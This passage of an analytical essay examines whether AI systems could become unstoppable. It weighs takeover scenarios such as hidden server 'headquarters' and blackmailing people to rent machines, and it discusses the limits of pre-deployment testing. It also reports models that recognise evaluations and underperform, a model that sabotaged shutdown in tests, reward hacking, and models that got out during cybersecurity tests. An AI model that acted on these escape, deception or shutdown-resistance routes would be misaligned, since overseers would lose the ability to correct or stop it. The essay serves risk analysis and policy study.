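The number is also growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, the capacity to run agents doubles about every five and a half months. Karnofsky's method counts only operations, so it would miss much of this growth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that chips can improve far more at running models than their raw speed suggests.

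The 2026 figures therefore come close to Karnofsky's hundreds of millions, but they cover the world's AI chips, which run many different models for many owners. Karnofsky imagined a single company running that many copies of one system.

Today's agents also fall short of his first premise, since OpenAI's completed less than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October. A hundred million unreliable agents could still be formidable at jobs where a computer can check the result, such as looking for flaws in software. For an attack on computer systems, it is more useful to compare their number with the around 5 million people who work in cybersecurity than with the world's population. A twentieth of those agents would match that workforce in number.

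### Computers have owners

Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of what manufacturers have shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Suppose all 171 million copies in the table were hostile and ran evenly across the world's chips. If the five companies switched off their machines, about 50 million copies would still be running on computers owned by others.

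Hostile copies would also have trouble finding idle machines. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Copies that worked for themselves would take computing power from paying customers, who would complain.

Karnofsky expects AI systems to get around this by establishing a "headquarters". They might recruit or blackmail people into renting servers for them, so that the property would officially belong to a human. They might trick a company into believing that its AI was doing its assigned work while the AI pursued its own plans. If they already operated military equipment, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government. He thinks a fairly modest site, possibly underground, could hold a huge population of AIs.

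Running a million copies in secret would be difficult with present hardware. At 10¹⁴ operations per second each, they would need about 100,000 H100s running at full speed. Epoch AI describes a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a cost of $35 billion. In proportion, a site with a seventh of that computing power would need about 157 megawatts, as much electricity as 130,000 American homes use, and cost $5 billion. It would be hard to hide, although its neighbours might not know what it was running.

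The copies could spread out over many smaller sites, and each site could shrink as the technology improved. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If electricity use fell ninefold each year, a million copies would need about 17 megawatts after one year and 2 megawatts after two. Karnofsky's fourth premise looks weak for 2026 but becomes more plausible each year for any fixed level of ability.

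Keeping the number of copies small might not be much safer. Karnofsky borrows a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with few AI systems and plenty of computers as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped system could rent or steal enough machines to multiply. This is harder at present because computing power is scarce and little of it sits unused.

### Whether ability brings power

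In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the step from capability to power that Bostrom and Karnofsky both take. They argue that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence. They distinguish what a system can do (its capability) from what its surroundings let it do (its power), so a model with no access to money, machines or networks may be very capable but have almost no power. They conclude that people can keep building more capable systems without losing control of them.

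*Existential and/or Normal Technology* highlights a diagram in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare two chains of events. In the usual account, more capable systems inevitably become more powerful, so safety work concentrates on keeping control of very powerful systems. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, people can also break the chain earlier by limiting the power that a capable system gets. They suggest auditing, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each program only the access it needs. They also expect working with AI and controlling it to make up a growing share of people's work (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

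They are right that capability is different from power, and the distinction shows how much Bostrom's second premise assumes. But their own argument assumes that AI systems get power mainly because people give it to them, which the others deny. A system that is good at hacking can take access that nobody granted, as OpenAI's models did in the July 2026 incident. Companies also have commercial reasons to grant access, because an agent that can spend money and change files is more useful than one that can only give advice.

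*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that they don't intend their account of how people and AI will divide work to cover "superintelligent" AI, a concept they consider incoherent as usually conceived. Their disagreement with Bostrom therefore remains partly unresolved. Karnofsky's argument doesn't need superintelligence, so it can't be dismissed on the grounds that the concept is incoherent.

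### What the most radical disempowerment would take

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that people would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. He distinguishes "power-to", the ability to do things, from "power-over", the ability to make others do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to by becoming wealthy, and patients gain it by becoming healthier. Arguments that AI will seek power usually concern power-to, so they need a further argument to show that people will be worse off.

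Bales argues that AI systems might dominate people by exercising illegitimate power over them, incapacitate people by taking away what they need to build good lives, or disenfranchise humanity by leaving it with no influence over the course of civilisation. Disenfranchisement comes closest to prepotence, but the two can differ. In one of Bales's examples, people keep control of most of the Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity has lost its say in most of what happens, but the AI systems have not transformed the Earth, so they would not be prepotent by the 2020 definition.

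AI systems might want power over people in order to use their labour or to prevent them from interfering. Bales points out that this motive depends on a "Goldilocks zone", in which the systems are strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their work or fear their resistance. Even then, the systems might do better by trading with people than by fighting them, since war harms the winner too.

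The other possibility is that AI systems take the resources that people need. This requires no Goldilocks zone, because even a system that people could not threaten might have a use for their land. But its goal would have to require resources on an enormous scale. Making as much money as possible, forever, is such a goal because it has no natural stopping point, whereas advising on one share purchase in the next minute takes very little.

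Bales ends with ten claims that affect how likely radical disempowerment is. Four are about goals, including whether some systems will have aims of this unlimited kind. Three are about the ability to gain power: whether the systems will be substantially more capable than people at relevant tasks, whether they will outnumber people, and whether people will voluntarily give them a lot of power. The other three are about circumstances, including whether the Goldilocks zone exists and whether force works better than cooperation. Disempowerment doesn't require all ten claims to be true, so multiplying their probabilities together would underestimate its likelihood.

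Bales concludes that the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if the assumptions of Bostrom and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky are correct. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he is sceptical of takeover. His argument is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that a very capable system would be in control. It has less force against Critch and Krueger, who do not assume that the systems have goals. Bales sets aside cases in which many systems with modest aims together do great damage, and a machine economy could become prepotent in that way.

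### Small forces that conquered large societies

People who think a modest advantage could be enough often cite the Spanish conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured Atahualpa, the ruler of an Inca empire of millions.

Neither Cortés nor Pizarro won with his own force alone. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. When he returned to besiege it, tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other rival cities fought on his side, and smallpox had already killed much of the population, including the new emperor. When Pizarro reached the Inca empire, Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother, and an epidemic had probably killed their father. Pizarro gained the support of Atahualpa's enemies, but an independent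 Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

The Portuguese conquest of Malacca in 1511 is a better test of technology and organisation, because disease did not favour the invaders. About 1,200 men took one of the richest ports in Asia and gained some control over the trade passing through it. But they never conquered much of the land behind it, and in 1521 a Chinese fleet defeated Portuguese ships near Guangzhou. Controlling a few key points gave the Portuguese a great deal of influence, but far less than controlling the whole region would have.

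The famous conquests are the ones that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, with much the same weapons as Cortés. Only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later.

Critch and Krueger count a system as unstoppable only if people could not stop it even by unanimously agreeing to try. Cortés was easy to stop by this standard, because if everyone in Mexico had suddenly agreed in 1519 to expel his 500 Spaniards, they would almost certainly have succeeded. No agreement could have stopped smallpox, even though it had no plan or intelligence. The conquests are therefore good evidence that a small force can overcome a divided society, but not that it could overcome a united one.

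AI systems might have equivalents of all three Spanish advantages. They could recruit human allies, exploit the rivalry between the United States and China, and perhaps release a pathogen. They would also already be inside the society they were attacking, know its languages, and run some of its equipment. But unlike the Aztecs, who had no warning, people have had decades to think about this danger.

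### Defensive AI

Bales argues that people resisting a hostile AI could use AI systems under their control to help close the gap in abilities, even if those systems were less sophisticated than the hostile one.

A simple model shows how much this might matter. Let H be the strength people have without AI, let T be the strength of all AI systems together, and let c be the fraction of T that acts against people. If the other AI systems do nothing, the hostile ones are stronger when:

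cT > H, or c > H/T

If the others defend people, the hostile ones are stronger only when:

cT > H + (1 − c)T, or c > ½(1 + H/T)

Suppose T is four times H. Without defensive AI, a quarter of all AI would be enough to overpower people. With defensive AI, the hostile side would need 62.5 per cent. As AI grows stronger relative to people, the first threshold falls towards zero and the second towards one half.

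Real conflicts are less symmetrical than this. An attacker may need to find only one flaw in a computer system, while its defenders have to fix them all. But defenders own the machines and can often use the best models first. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that models anyone can download are six to seven months behind the leading private ones in hacking ability. Its polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

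Defenders lose the advantage of finding a flaw first if they take weeks to get the fix to users. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but not yet delivered to users.

### Rivalry and warning shots

Competition between AI systems could also raise the level of capability needed to overcome human resistance. Bales suggests that if several systems are competing for power, people might ally with some against others. But he also cites research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while having many trading partners can make war more likely because a country depends less on each one. By analogy, each AI system would have less reason to keep the peace in a world with many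 of them.

A serious but survivable accident could give people time to act. Cappelen and colleagues suggest using such accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful systems. They acknowledge that countries would have to agree that the danger was real and then give up the benefits of advanced AI while their rivals were tempted to continue. A ban could at least target AI chips, which are scarce and hard to make. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company makes most of the AI chips in American data centres.

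Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts that people could stop a takeover in time. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which most people don't attack the government until they see a chance of winning together. Capable systems would have a similar reason to wait, so the incidents people saw would tend to come from weaker or more reckless ones. Governments that took a year to respond would also face 4.6 times as many agents as when the warning came, if capacity kept growing at its recent rate.

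### Collusion and dependence

Defensive AI and rivalry protect people only if AI systems do not join forces. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies or countries would give little protection if their systems preferred to cooperate with each other. If they did cooperate, c in the model above could jump from almost zero to almost one. The danger is greatest if most systems are copies of a few models, because a flaw in a model's goals would be in every copy. Buying defensive AI from several developers would help only if their models did not have the same flaws.

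Dependence on AI makes people less willing to use their power to stop it. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Switching it all off would then cost the owners $7 billion to $15 billion a day in lost sales, before counting the harm to their customers. Li and Bye are not sure demand will grow that fast. If the leading developers' revenue instead follows its recent trend, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, or nearly $3 billion a day. Owners might accept a day of such losses to stop an obvious attack, but they would be much slower to accept months of them because of a suspicion.

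## How prepotence could be tested for before deployment

No safe experiment could show directly that an AI system is prepotent. A system is prepotent if people could not stop it once it was released, so a complete test would have to release it and then try to stop it. If the attempt failed, the test would have caused the catastrophe, and if it succeeded, it would show only that people had stopped the system once. Developers therefore have to infer whether a system is prepotent from smaller tests and from what they know about the world outside the laboratory.

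Physicists had a similar problem before the first nuclear test in 1945, when some wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could replace it. In 1954, American designers expected a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would barely react. Those scientists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, and nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

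### Unrecognised prepotence

What Critch and Krueger call "unrecognised prepotence" can happen in two orders.

A system may become prepotent only after its release. A test before release could easily miss this risk, because the system might not yet have the abilities or the position that later make it unstoppable. Its developers might also miss the change as it happens. They might not collect information about what the system does in the world, might collect it without paying attention, or might study it carefully and still fail to work out where the system is heading.

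Alternatively, the system may already be prepotent when its developers release it. They might never have checked, or they might have checked and wrongly concluded that it was not prepotent. Better tests would help most in this case.

In either order, the system is more likely than usual to be unsurvivable, because developers choose safeguards based on what they think a system can do. A company that believes its model cannot break into other computers has little reason to isolate it.

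Critch and Krueger want a rigorous scientific theory for recognising prepotence, and it would have to allow for systems whose behaviour hides what they can do. Selection alone could produce such systems, without any intention to deceive. Suppose a developer makes 100 candidate models, of which 20 have a dangerous skill, and rejects every model that shows the skill in a test. If the test detects 18 of the 20, the share of dangerous models falls from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent (2 of the remaining 82). But if the test missed those two because of how they behave rather than by chance, repeating it would not find them.

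Testing can also cause the release it is supposed to prevent. Critch and Krueger imagine developers who suspect that a system is both prepotent and misaligned, and whose security fails while they are experimenting on it to learn more. A much milder case of the same problem occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, when models got out during cybersecurity tests.

### Ruling prepotence out

It is easier to show that a system is not prepotent than to show that it is. An inability argument takes three steps:

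1. A system would need a certain skill to become unstoppable.
2. This system lacks the skill.
3. So this system cannot become unstoppable.

A system that lacks even one skill necessary for prepotence is not prepotent, however impressive it is in other ways. If testers are unsure whether the system has the skill, the chance that it is prepotent is no higher than the chance that it has the skill.

The first step is hard to establish because a model that cannot copy itself might still become prepotent by another route. Critch and Krueger think that research ability, replication and persuasion might each be sufficient, so testers need to find an indispensable skill that the model lacks for each route. If they put the chance that the model has that skill at no more than 2 per cent for each of the three routes, the chance that any of them is open is at most 6 per cent. That figure excludes routes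 nobody has thought of and the possibility that several systems could become prepotent together.

The second step relies on failed tests, which are weaker evidence than successful ones. GPT-5.1 failed all 85 attempts in Palisade's replication experiment. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. At that rate, a hundred independent attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

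Testers may also miss abilities that clearer instructions, better tools or a little extra training could reveal, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Some researchers reduce this problem by testing versions of a model that developers have not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

Even a correct finding that a system lacks an ability can become outdated. In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A's system acquired its missing ability from a published algorithm. A model that cannot do part of a task might also pay a person to do it. An inability argument is therefore most reliable when the missing element is hard to supply quickly. Software can acquire a new programming skill in an afternoon, but it cannot acquire a fleet of robots able to maintain power stations that quickly.

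### Why passing every part proves little

Developers often test a dangerous activity in parts because that is safer than testing the whole. Suppose an activity has five steps and a model succeeds at each 80 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent and the model gets one try at each, it completes all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If it gets three independent tries at each step, its chance of passing any one step rises to 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 per cent, and of completing all five to 96 per cent.

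For n steps, with a success rate of p and k tries at each, the general formula is:

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ

| Success rate at each of five steps | One try per step | Three tries per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | 51% |
| 80% | 33% | 96% |
| 95% | 77% | 99.9% |

The number of tries matters most for mediocre models. A model that succeeds half the time at each step looks harmless if it gets only one try, but with three tries it is more likely than not to finish.

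Retrying helps only if the model can tell that it has failed and is still free to try again. If each failure gave defenders an even chance of ending the whole attempt, the 96 per cent in the example would fall to 55 per cent. A test on undefended machines can't measure that chance, because no defenders are there to notice the failures.

The 33 per cent also depends on the assumption that the steps are independent. With the same scores on the separate steps, a hundred complete attempts could produce anywhere from no successes, if each step failed in a different twenty attempts, to eighty, if all five steps failed in the same twenty.

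Completing the whole chain would still not show that a system was prepotent, because people might have other ways to stop it.

### How good the evidence is

Uuk and colleagues made the most systematic attempt so far to judge the evidence. They drew eight properties from published accounts of how people might lose control of a power-seeking AI system, and graded 19 studies that tested for them. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments.

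They graded each assessment on three kinds of validity. For replication, the questions would be roughly as follows:

- Construct validity: did the test measure replication, or something easier, such as copying a file?
- Content validity: did it cover every stage, including obtaining computers and keeping the copies running?
- External validity: would the result hold outside the laboratory, with real defences and other models?

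Three of the authors independently scored each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority score stood. A study's evidence was rated "speculative" if any kind of validity was scored "insufficient". Otherwise, it was rated "highly" plausible or implausible if at least two scores were "reasonable", and "weakly" plausible or implausible if most were "caution". Evidence pointing towards the property was rated plausible, and evidence pointing away from it implausible. The verdict on a property followed the best evidence, but was also "speculative" if studies pointing in opposite directions roughly balanced.

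| Property | Meaning | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Verdict under stricter / more generous scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | Planning and acting towards goals without help | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
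| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the way training scores its behaviour | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible / weakly plausible |
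| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to achieve something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible / highly plausible |

Their overall verdict, that loss of control is "weakly plausible", summarises this table. It grades the strength of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is, so it means neither "unlikely" nor "more likely than not". In one of the reward-hacking studies, models rewrote their own reward function in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, yet the property was still graded weakly plausible. An almost certain danger could be graded "speculative" if nobody had studied it well.

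The three raters agreed unanimously on 60 per cent of the 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on nearly all the rest. They would often have agreed by chance, because about 79 per cent of the individual ratings were "caution". One standard measure that corrects for chance agreement gives only 0.24 out of 1, while another, designed for lopsided ratings like these, gives 0.67.

No study earned a "reasonable" score for external validity. Most of the self-preservation evidence, for example, came from staged crises in which the model was given a goal it could achieve only through harmful action, so the models may have been solving a puzzle or playing a part. Without that score, a study could reach a "highly" verdict only by doing well on both other kinds of validity. Only one did, and it provided evidence against situational awareness.

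Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. They point out that even this sample produced no finding stronger than "weakly plausible". The age of the evidence biases it the other way, because the studies tested models available up to mid-2025 and METR's time horizons have grown many times longer since then.

The review also does not model how the eight properties combine. The literature treats them as necessary for loss of control to a power-seeking system, but nobody knows whether all eight together would be sufficient. Some might reinforce others. For instance, a system that understood its own circumstances might be better at both deception and replication.

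Even if each property really is necessary, the negative verdict on situational awareness would be a shaky basis for an inability argument, which would claim that models without situational awareness can't cause this kind of loss of control. Situational awareness was the only property whose verdict reversed under more generous scoring, and newer models seem to have more of it. The argument also would not cover a machine economy, which could become prepotent without any of its parts understanding its own situation.

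Better studies could remove some of these weaknesses, but perhaps not all. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers can never achieve high external validity when testing for the most dangerous properties, because a sufficiently realistic test would itself be dangerous.

### Whether anyone can safely test a capable planner

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that for some systems this problem has no solution at present. Their paper, published in the journal Science, concerns "long-term planning agents", which prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long period. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary of the paper, describes the dilemma as how to learn whether a system would escape human control without giving it the opportunity. The argument runs roughly as follows:

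1. A sufficiently capable long-term planner usually has a reason to stop people from interfering with its goal.
2. To find out whether it would act on that reason, testers have to offer it an opportunity, either real or fake.
3. If the opportunity is real, the system might take it and succeed, so the test is unsafe.
4. If the opportunity is fake and the system realises this, it has a reason to behave well until its release, so the test is uninformative.

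The test is less informative the more often a dangerous system recognises it as a test and passes. Suppose testers initially put the chance that a system is dangerous at 10 per cent, and that safe systems always pass. If a dangerous system would pass only a fifth of the time, a pass lowers the testers' estimate to about 2 per cent. If it would pass nine times out of ten, the estimate falls only to about 9 per cent, and if it would always pass, the estimate stays at 10 per cent.

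Testers could try to fool the system with a convincing fake opportunity. Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, accepted in an interview with the Center for AI Policy that this should work for a while, but he expects it to stop working as soon as a system can recognise the trick. Researchers might have years of successful results by then, but all of them would come from systems that could not recognise it, so they would be no guide to the first system that could. Testers might do better if the system could never be sure whether an opportunity was real, since it would then risk exposure every time it took one. Tests and real opportunities would have to remain indistinguishable to the system, however capable it became.

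Another reply is to test what a system can do instead of what it would choose to do. Testers can safely let a planner try to break out of a sealed computer if it is unable to. Cohen and his co-authors' argument does not rule this out, because it applies only to "sufficiently capable" systems. But it is difficult to know which systems are that capable before the test begins, and an argument that a system is unable to escape may not be reliable enough to settle the question.

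The premise about motives is also open to question. Cohen agrees that some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", but says that nobody knows how to make them reliably. He has proposed a design that would lack the dangerous incentive. The system works in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward it receives during the current session, which ends before the door opens. Nothing it does to the outside world can affect that reward, so it has no incentive to intervene there. The design would be inconvenient for most businesses, which want systems that can act in the world.

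The argument applies less clearly to current language models. In the interview, Cohen called them reinforcement learners (systems that learn from reward), but "not very strong ones", because most of their ability came from imitating human text. Developers have relied more on reinforcement learning since then, which makes his concern more relevant.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planners. *Position* (2025), a paper on the regulation of AI agents, instead proposes rules based on the sequences of actions an agent takes autonomously. A regulator could check how long an agent runs without human approval even if nobody could discover its aims. But limits on each agent might not prevent thousands of closely supervised agents from having a large combined effect.

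The argument seems right about tests that rely on a capable system revealing its intentions through its behaviour. People can still learn about such a system by examining how its developers trained it, what it has access to and who could switch it off. Looking inside the model might also help, although Uuk and colleagues compare this to understanding how a virus works, which isn't enough to predict how it will spread through a population.

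### Models that recognise tests or underperform

The fourth step of Cohen's argument is no longer hypothetical. When Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model often said that it was being evaluated, so Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. Testers can't assume that a model that recognises a test will behave as it would elsewhere, although it may.

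Models may also perform below their ability in tests. Two of the studies that Uuk and colleagues graded found signs of this, but each had a serious weakness, so the evidence from both was only "speculative". For example, if a hypothetical model completed 16 per cent of a set of coding tasks presented as ordinary work, but only 10 per cent of the same tasks presented as safety research, the lower score would understate its ability.

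A tester who used only the safety version would underestimate the model's ability by more than a third. The model was not necessarily hiding dangerous abilities to get itself released, since the way testers described the work might have caused the drop. Either way, the low score would not be due to a lack of ability, and testers might not realize this.

This makes success stronger evidence than failure in tests of capability. A model cannot easily fake success on a task with a checkable answer, such as breaking into a well-defended computer, but it can fail at something it is able to do. Underperformance therefore weakens inability arguments, the most useful arguments testers have, because they depend on failures. In tests of propensity, bad behaviour is the more informative result, because a model might fake good behaviour.

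Developers increasingly use AI systems to test and monitor other AI systems, so both the model being tested and the model helping to test it might underperform. Using a different developer's model as the tester would reduce the risk that both have the same fault.

### Precursors and warning levels

Researchers can test for precursors to prepotence before a system is dangerous to test. These include the ability to replicate, resist shutdown and improve the software that surrounds a model. Each result applies to a particular combination of model, tools, task and budget, so it is evidence about one capability, not about whether a system could escape human control altogether.

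Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a test in which Palisade Research gave models a task and then tried to shut down the environment they were working in. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model. The results are evidence about the models' propensity to resist shutdown, but Palisade could still end the experiment at any time, so the models were nowhere near unstoppable.

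Tkeshelashvili and colleagues organise such findings using a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of approaching threats. They track seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. They then define five warning levels above a baseline.

| Level | Main criteria |
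| --- | --- |
| 0: Baseline | Nobody has seen the indicators anywhere |
| 1: Low | Indicators appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: Medium | Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies find the same indicator |
| 3: High | Incidents in real use form a consistent pattern, two or more indicators appear together, or the behaviour becomes more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4: Severe | Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, and there is concealment and measurable harm |
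| 5: Emergency | Controls have broken down, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what the current level is. Some recent incidents would be hard to assign to a level. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's models were undergoing controlled tests, which suggests Level 1, but they compromised another company's real systems.

The scale works better for a system that becomes prepotent slowly after its release than for one that is already prepotent when released. Its higher levels depend on incidents in real use, so a system that avoided visible incidents would not raise the level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 the systems might already be widely used, and that people might have too little time to contain them. They also doubt that one-off tests will be enough for the next generation of models, and recommend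 continuous monitoring after release.

### Testing the controls as well as the model

Most of these tests examine the AI system, but prepotence depends just as much on whether people can stop it. Safety engineers can examine that side with *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), in which they treat an accident as a failure of control. They list the losses they want to prevent, draw the loop through which a controller gives commands and receives information, and look for commands that could be unsafe. Then they work out what might cause each unsafe command.

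*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* adapts the method to systems that contain AI. For an order to halt an AI system, the four kinds of unsafe command would be:

- Nobody gives the order when it is needed, perhaps because the monitoring shows nothing wrong.
- Someone gives it when it is not needed, and cuts off a service that people depend on.
- The order comes at the wrong time, such as after the system has copied itself elsewhere.
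- The halt lasts for the wrong length of time, for example if officials lift restrictions while dormant copies survive.

Timing and duration are especially difficult with AI because it can act much faster than the people controlling it. The paper also considers a system that obeys commands only when they do not interfere with its own goals. The halt would then fail even if every other part of the loop worked perfectly.

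An analysis of this kind can find faults that no test of the model would reveal. The failed automatic stop at OpenAI in September 2026 was a fault in the controls that would have existed however well the model behaved. The analysis might also show that no workable set of controls exists for a proposed system, which would be a good reason not to build it.

So far, the adaptation covers only a simple loop in which people control one AI system already in operation. It leaves out groups of agents, systems that modify themselves and cases where nobody is in charge, all of which matter for prepotence. No hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every danger, and it is still unknown whether this one would work for a system with general human-level abilities.

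Developers and governments could supplement the analysis with drills in which they try to stop a harmless program running in several countries. They might time each step, from noticing the program to removing the last copy, and repeat the drill without warning the staff. A failed drill would be clear evidence that people could not yet stop something more dangerous, but a successful one would be weaker evidence that they could, because the harmless program would not be trying to keep running.

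## Thresholds in company policies and law

AI companies turn test results into rules by setting capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines these as levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated frontier AI safety policies in 2025.

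No company has a threshold for prepotence as a whole. Their policies cover separate abilities that might contribute to it, and the leading developers disagree about which abilities need a threshold. The policy that Anthropic listed as current on 2 December 2026 took effect on 8 July. The latest version of its policy that Google DeepMind lists dates from 17 April 2026. OpenAI set its thresholds in April 2025 and added further safety reviews in November 2026.

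### Automated research

All three companies have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, the ability closest to technological autonomy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also mentions energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company tests only AI research, which it finds easier to assess. Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations:

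- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI helped much. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

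"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. Suppose that normal progress multiplies a model's effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for better methods) by g in a year. If research speeds up by a factor of a, the yearly gain becomes:

G = gᵃ

In Anthropic's example, g is 9, so doubling the rate gives 9² = 81.

In August 2026, Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. In the example, that would mean a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. Nobody can measure progress that precisely, and METR found that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

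On 9 November, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A day later, Anthropic said in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", as quoted by Zinner. The two statements are compatible because the second covers the company's whole research effort rather than a single model.

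Relying on expectations is sensible, since Anthropic admits that it noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. But it has not published which models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

Anthropic's July 2026 revision shows how hard the threshold is to define. Suppose easy discoveries have run out, so people alone would make progress at half the old rate, and AI restores the old rate. AI has then doubled the speed of research, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because overall progress is not accelerating. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement. But half the company's progress would already depend on AI, and such dependence can make a technology hard to give up.

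OpenAI uses two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI does not define "superhuman research scientist", and adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which the GPT-5.5 system card listed no outside evaluator.

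Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set one threshold at AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI algorithms, at comparable cost. Another covered AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, but the framework didn't specify by how much.

The same acceleration could therefore meet one company's threshold and fall well short of another's. A sustained doubling would meet Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a fivefold speed-up. Google would decide whether a doubling counted as "substantial".

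### What crossing a threshold requires

Anthropic promised more in 2023 than it does now. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

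For the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and better attacks on its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed the last goal in October 2026 for its safeguards against biological weapons.

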